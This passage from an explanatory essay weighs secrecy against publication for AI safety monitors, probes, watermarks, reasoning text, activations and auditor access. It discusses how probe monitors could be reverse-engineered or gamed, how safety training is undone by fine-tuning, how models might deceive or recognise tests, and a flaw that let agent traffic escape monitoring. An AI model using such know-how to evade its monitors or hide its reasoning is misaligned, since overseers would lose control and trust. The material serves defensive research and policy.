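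Barez and colleagues expect that sufficiently capable models could learn from published methods how to represent information in ways that resist analysis. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* warns that if developers train their models against published tests for deception, the models would pass those tests but might still deceive in ways nobody had thought to test for. The paper recommends keeping some tests in reserve. This is a better reason for secrecy than most, because a test loses much of its value once it has shaped the training.

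### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should not depend on the secrecy of its design, so that the design "can be stolen by the enemy without causing trouble". The mathematician Claude Shannon later put this more briefly as "The enemy knows the system being used." Only the key, a random number, has to stay secret. Its owner can replace a stolen key in moments, while replacing a design takes years.

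Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, apply this history to AI. They concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack, but they object to relying on secrecy because it creates false confidence and keeps outsiders from finding flaws. Since flaws exist whether or not anyone publishes them, security researchers have come to favour coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer privately, then publishes after a delay that leaves time for a repair.

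This may not carry over fully to monitors, for two reasons. Hall and colleagues discuss the first under Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Many AI systems depend on such measures, and publishing a measure makes it easier to game. They know of no good parallel in security for a system that becomes less useful just because people know how it works. A probe's score is such a measure because it stands in for harm, and a harmful prompt can still get a low score.

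The second reason is that some flaws are hard to repair. Hall and colleagues mention Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison for AI than computer security, mainly because vulnerabilities are difficult to fix in both AI and biosecurity. How difficult a fix is depends on how the developer released the model. A company can quickly retrain a probe on its own service, so a short delay before publication is useful. If a flaw affects weights that people have already downloaded, the delay gives the developer time to prepare a better version, but nobody can recall the old copies.

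### Which parts of a monitor work like a key

A monitor that follows Kerckhoffs's principle should remain effective when attackers know everything about its design except a secret key. It is unclear what could serve as that key.

| Part of the monitor | Does it work like a key? | What an attacker gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of probe, layers it reads, training method | No | A general idea of what the monitor responds to |
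| Policy on what to block | No | Little, since users need to know the rules anyway |
| Training examples | Partly | A view of which attacks the probe has never encountered |
| Threshold | Only weakly | Knowledge of how suspicious a prompt may look |
| Trained weights | Partly | With the model's activations, a private copy of the monitor |
| Random seed | Yes, if the method really depends on it | The hidden choices, until the defender picks a new seed |

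A threshold is a poor key because it contains so little information. If an operator picks one of 1,000 possible values, an attacker lacks only

$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10 \text{ bits}$$

of information, compared with 128 bits for a common size of encryption key. Every visible refusal also reveals something about where the threshold lies. And the operator can't choose it freely, because it has to balance missed attacks against false alarms.

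A probe's trained weights look more like a key, since nobody could guess the roughly 188,000 weights in a probe of the size that Cunningham and colleagues describe. But the weights follow from the model's activations and the training examples, so someone with the same model and similar examples could probably train a probe that behaves much the same. Keeping the probe secret may therefore achieve little for an open-weight model. For a closed model, most of the protection comes from the secrecy of the model itself, and even that may be incomplete, since Dong and colleagues could detect injections without the target model's own activations.

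A stolen probe is harder to replace than a stolen key, because retraining on the same data will probably produce a similar probe with similar blind spots. An operator could train several detectors with different weaknesses and vary which one checks each request. Fenaux and colleagues think their results support mixing defences and keeping the choice hidden.

Watermarking shows what a real key looks like. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a developer recognise text its model wrote. In the system that *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) describes, the grammar of each sentence selects one of several word lists for the next sentence, and the model slightly favours the tokens on that list:

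$$\ell'_v = \ell_v + \delta\,\mathbf{1}[v \in G]$$

Here $\ell_v$ is the model's score for token $v$, $G$ is the active list, and $\delta$ is the bonus for tokens on it. Suppose each list contains a quarter of the vocabulary. A 20-token sentence written by a person would have about five tokens from any given list, while a watermarked one might have twelve from the active list. Chance alone would produce twelve or more tokens from a given list in about one of every 1,000 sentences of that length.

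Everything about this watermarking system is public except the random seed used to fill the lists. An attacker who wants to forge the watermark has to learn the lists from watermarked text. The lists can therefore leak through use, but the owner can replace them with new random ones. A probe's weights can't be replaced at random in the same way, because they have to match something the model represents.

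Some detectors can include a little randomness. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* assumes that an attacker knows how its backdoor test works and controls the suspect model's training. Only the defender knows the ordinary texts used in the test and the random seed for the fine-tuning. Both are easy to change, which makes them better secrets than a threshold. They protect the test only if its result depends on them in a way the attacker can't anticipate.

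An operator can estimate how much a monitor depends on secrecy by testing it twice, once against attackers who know only the design and once against attackers who know everything. If, for example, the first group succeeded in 4% of attempts and the second in 60%, secrecy would account for the difference of 56 percentage points, and a single leak could remove most of the protection. If the second group succeeded in only 6%, publication would pose much less risk. Barez and colleagues recommend pre-deployment testing of the second kind, against adversaries who fully know the safeguards.

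### What researchers and companies hold back

Researchers mostly decide for themselves what to withhold. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) reported that fine-tuning could remove a model's safety training, and the researchers withheld the altered weights, the dataset and the exact methods. This kept their own model out of circulation, but others still worked out how to remove safety training, and there are now thousands of altered models.

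Interpretability papers differ widely in how they treat the risk of helping attackers. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) states in a conference checklist that the work poses no risk requiring safeguards. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) acknowledges that better ways to locate and change a model's components could help people attack the model's weaknesses, so it reports summary results on simple tasks and releases no harmful prompts. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026), which studies how a language model identifies insecure code, warns that its findings could help people evade such a detector, but judges that the benefits of transparency outweigh this risk.

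All three positions may be right for the work they cover. An attacker learns almost nothing from a circuit for simple arithmetic, for example. But each position is the researchers' own judgement, usually given in a few sentences. The second and third papers show that even fundamental research can raise the question of whether it could help attackers.

Research on AI agents that attack computer systems carries more obvious risks, but the practices for handling them are no more settled. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) found that 91% of the papers it reviewed protected the researchers' own laboratory from accidents, while only 15% gave concrete measures against malicious use of the agent by others. Half did not release their code, but only 7% described this as a security measure. In 17% of the papers, the researchers got past a model's safeguards and did not tell its provider, which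 coordinated disclosure requires.

A company that offers interpretability as a service can limit what its users do. Goodfire built Ember, a tool that lets people steer a model by adjusting its features. Before releasing it, the company removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also filtered what users could send and receive. Safety researchers could ask for access to the removed features, and Goodfire decided case by case.

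The filter makes casual misuse harder, because an ordinary user can't turn up a feature for malicious behaviour. It also removes the features that someone testing a model's defences would most want to study, which is presumably why Goodfire made an exception for researchers. But a filter on one company's tool doesn't restrict what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. With enough skill and computing power, they can train a sparse autoencoder and look for the missing features, or they can fine-tune the model, which takes less of both.

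## What explanations, reasoning text and auditors' access expose

A company gives some people information about its model that isn't in published papers. Users may get an explanation of an answer or the reasoning behind it, a supplier of monitoring software may handle the model's activations, and an auditor may see almost everything. Any of them can misuse the information or have it stolen, and it sometimes reveals more than the company intended.

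### Explanations shown to users

Research on such leaks began with models far simpler than today's chatbots. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, tested whether an explanation could reveal that somebody's record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, learning that a person's record was included would disclose their diagnosis. The explanations were scores for how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. A model tends to be very sure about records it trained on, so small changes to them hardly affect the output and their scores are low. On several tabular and image datasets, the scores leaked a significant amount of information about whose records were used in training. Explanations made by actually altering the input and observing the output leaked less.

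An explanation can also give away the model. For a linear model, the slope of the output with respect to the input is simply the list of weights:

$$f(x) = w^\top x + b \quad\Rightarrow\quad \nabla f(x) = w$$

A single explanation of this kind therefore discloses every weight. A probe is usually linear too, but it works on activations, which users don't see. If a service told users which words raised a probe's score, they would learn which words to change, though not the probe's weights. A company can keep the full explanation for the staff who review complaints and tell the user only which rule applied, but then the toxicologist whose question the system wrongly refused learns very little about why.

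The result about training records may not carry over to language models, which are trained on much of their text only once or a few times and so memorise less of each document. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried existing tests for whether a text was in the training data on models with up to 12 billion parameters. The tests used the models' output probabilities and in most settings did barely better than guessing. The risk is greater when a company fine-tunes a model repeatedly on a small set of customer records.

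With language models, an explanation seems more likely to leak the prompt. In Anthropic's test with odd and even numbers, Claude never mentioned the reward described in its system prompt, but the activation verbaliser's descriptions did. A service that showed such descriptions to users could reveal a developer's confidential instructions even if the model's replies did not.

### Reasoning text

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the announcement, attributed this decision to user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Hiding the reasoning helps with monitoring because it removes the pressure to make the text presentable to customers. A company that shows customers raw reasoning will want it to be polite and free of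 dangerous details, and may train the model accordingly, which can teach the model to leave out what a monitor needs to see.

In February 2025, by contrast, Anthropic let users read the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly to help them check the model's answers. It warned that attackers might use the reasoning to write better jailbreaks. Three months later, with the Claude 4 models, it began using a smaller model to summarise the longest reasoning.

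Competitors can use reasoning text as training data, and they may not need much of it. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions, each paired with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The model's score on a 30-question mathematics exam rose from 8 to 15. The exam is short and the model was already capable, so this doesn't prove that 1,000 examples can transfer all of a stronger model's knowledge. However, an ordinary customer could easily collect that many examples, so a company can't prevent such copying just by limiting heavy users. The copy may also lack the original's safeguards, which makes copying a security concern as well as a commercial one.

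Showing only a summary of a model's reasoning protects the raw text but makes it harder for users and researchers to study. A second model writes the summary and can omit important steps, so a developer whose agent obeyed an instruction planted in a web page may not be able to find where it went wrong. Outside researchers who have only summaries can't measure how well a monitor would work on the raw reasoning.

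Companies can still show the raw reasoning text to a few people under an agreement. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let its evaluators use internal models and read their raw reasoning. Such access works well for judging a model's general behaviour, but it doesn't help the developer whose agent was misled.

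### Stored activations

Activations can expose a user's text, although engineers have often treated them as safe because nobody can read a list of numbers. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes systems that rely on this supposed safety by keeping the text on trusted machines and sending only activations to other computers.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proved that, under standard methods of training, a transformer of the usual kind almost surely gives different prompts different activations. If $h(x)$ stands for the activations that prompt $x$ produces, then

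$$x \neq x' \;\Rightarrow\; h(x) \neq h(x')$$

"Almost surely" means that the exceptions have a probability of zero. No two prompts share the same activations, so the activations contain all the information in the prompt. This alone would not make recovery practical, but the researchers also built a method that recovers the exact prompt in time proportional to its length. The method requires the model's weights, so activations from an open-weight model are the most exposed.

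A rough calculation makes the result less surprising. A model with a vocabulary of about 120,000 entries needs only 17 bits to identify a token. An activation of 4,096 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up

$$4096 \times 16 = 65{,}536 \text{ bits}$$

which is nearly 4,000 times as much. There is plenty of room for the token alongside whatever else the model has computed.

Activations from deep inside the model can also reveal the prompt, although they are more abstract. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama 3 8B. The recovered text scored 86.9 out of 100 for matching the original tokens and 95.2 for similar meaning. For prompts of about 1,000 tokens, a method that doesn't need the model's weights scored 81.6 for matching tokens, though it probably does worse on text unlike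 the examples it learned from. None of the four defences they tested fully prevented recovery. They name a safety auditor as a possible attacker, because someone with permission to inspect activations could secretly save them and recover the prompts later.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* concludes that anyone who stores or sends activations is in effect handling the user's exact words, and should have the same data-protection duties as someone handling the text. In 2024 the data protection commissioner in Hamburg argued that a model's weights are not personal data. The paper points out that this argument concerned training data and did not address activations computed from a user's prompt. Regulators may disagree with the paper's view of the law, but protecting activations like text is sensible engineering anyway. If a user deletes a conversation, the company should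 also delete the activations saved from it. An outside firm that runs the probes on its own computers needs the same security as a firm that receives the conversations.

A monitor rarely needs to keep activations once it has computed a score. Fifteen 16-bit scores total 240 bits, which can identify at most about 14 tokens, so nobody could rebuild a long prompt from them. The scores can still be sensitive, since a log may record that a named customer's messages repeatedly set off a probe for self-harm. Training a new probe does require saved activations, but a developer can reduce the privacy risk by taking them from invented conversations, as several of the teams described earlier did.

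### What auditors gain from deeper access

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside evaluators of advanced models have tested them through an interface much like the one customers use. Such tests can show how a model responds to prompts, but not whether the company's monitors cover all of its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, or whether anyone reads the alarms.

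In auditing games, black-box tools and searches of the training data mostly did better than tools that rely on activations. An auditor who can choose what to ask for may therefore learn more from training data, transcripts and staff interviews than from a full set of activations. But an auditor who suspects that a model recognises tests has good reason to ask for activations too, because Claude's activations often indicated suspicion of a test that never appeared in its text.

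In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get roughly the access an employee doing similar work would have, usually in the company's own offices. The first took place in March 2026, when a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several vulnerabilities Anthropic had not known about. One of them could make the system misclassify agents' traffic and monitor much less of it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This is strong evidence for giving evaluators deeper access, because a tester outside the company would probably not have found the flaw.

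The second, METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI, also showed how limited such access can be. The evaluators spent six days on site and could ask how OpenAI had assembled the transcripts, then request a fuller set. But they could not query the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

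### What deeper access puts at risk

Auditors who access a model's internals remotely need credentials that work over the internet, and anyone who steals those credentials gets the same access. Charnock and colleagues warn that an attacker might then copy the weights, remove safety controls or insert backdoors. The danger is greatest where the auditor can read activations, fine-tune the model or download its weights.

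Attackers have targeted auditors. METR (2026) disclosed in *Update on Security at METR* that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its public systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident. The first would have been more serious if the key had opened an unreleased model, and the second if the connection had led to a collection of users' activations.

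Auditors who work on site bring different risks. They may overhear conversations about unrelated projects, and they will remember how engineers solved a problem even if they take no notes. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, logging what they do and requiring a waiting period before they can join a competitor. In the United States, certain senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking a paid job at a bank they examined. With restrictions like these, an evaluator might be less likely to carry secrets to a competitor than an employee who is free to change jobs.

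A company may also fear what an audit will uncover. After a data breach at Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over a security consultant's report. If audits remain voluntary, a company can avoid this legal risk by refusing inspection.

### What the withheld examples changed

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report is an unusually clear case of auditors and the public seeing different evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without employee-like access. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophic harm as low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling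 out misalignment".

The internal version included examples left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much. Withholding such examples can be justified, because a detailed account of what a monitor missed may help an attacker get past it. The reviewers found a reasonable compromise by telling readers how the examples had changed their view without publishing them.

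That compromise depended on Anthropic's goodwill, because Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed during its checks. The terms have since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), adds that the team has six members, who use company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic can't veto their risk analysis.

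### What rules ask for

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most capable models, signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as Charnock and colleagues quote it. The code allows exceptions, for example if a company searched early and found nobody qualified. After release, signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions of these models, including their chains of thought, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access over the internet, on their own premises or on hardware they supply.

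The code's security provisions require signatories to state which attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders, and to protect unreleased weights. A company must therefore give some outsiders access while guarding against insiders. These aims are compatible if evaluators go through the same vetting and logging as employees, but a company reluctant to share access could cite the security provisions as a reason to limit it.

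According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. How much the auditors learn will probably depend on their contracts with the companies. A 2026 Illinois law goes further and requires an independent audit every year of whether the largest developers comply with it.

### Offices, query tools and redactions

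A company can limit what an audit exposes by controlling where the auditor works, what they can compute, or what they can publish.

| Arrangement | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access on the company's premises | Auditors can follow unexpected leads, and the data stay in the building | Auditors still remember what they saw |
| Limited query tool | Auditors get results without seeing weights or conversations | They can investigate only what the tool allows |
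| Redacted public report | Many people can read the findings | Readers can't check conclusions that rest on missing evidence |

Other industries have long used on-site inspection. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable offices at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. In patent cases, experts read a company's source code on secured computers and can't take copies away. Under the same arrangements, a company could let an auditor study a model's activations and weights without sending them anywhere. This would also reduce the risk that an auditor saves activations to recover prompts from them later.

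With a query tool, the auditor might submit a probe and learn only what fraction of conversations it flags. The tool has to limit the number of queries about any one conversation. Exact answers to 4,096 independent linear queries about an activation of 4,096 numbers would determine the whole activation, and perhaps reveal the user's text. Averages over many thousands of conversations reveal far less about each user, but they would not have led anyone to the flaw that METR found in March, which came from how Anthropic had set up its software. Query tools are therefore better for repeated measurements than for a first investigation.

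Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible and not only their verdicts, so that companies can copy one another's safety practices, outside scientists can help set standards, and the public can tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face incident, accepts that redactions and limited staff make complete openness impossible, and says that the report left out METR's prompts and code. Even so, Cotra writes, a careful reader could reach a view of that evidence "about as good as mine".

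METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can't check the redacted evidence, and much of it had several plausible interpretations, so they have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

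METR did keep the right to say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, also describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR saw the full text and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. These measures make it harder for a company to hide a bad result by claiming confidentiality. Charnock and colleagues want them to be standard, with a narrow right to redact and editorial control for the evaluator. They also mention that a contract could let a developer withdraw before the findings appear. That would undo much of the benefit, because a company could withdraw whenever the findings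 were bad enough.

Developers could also disclose such information confidentially to a public body. When a committee of the British Parliament asked for the unredacted study, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of December 4. White conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, replied the same day that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by December 11. Byrne's objection is strong because a parliamentary committee doesn't develop AI. However, the information could also leak from the committee, so the committee would need its own secure arrangements.
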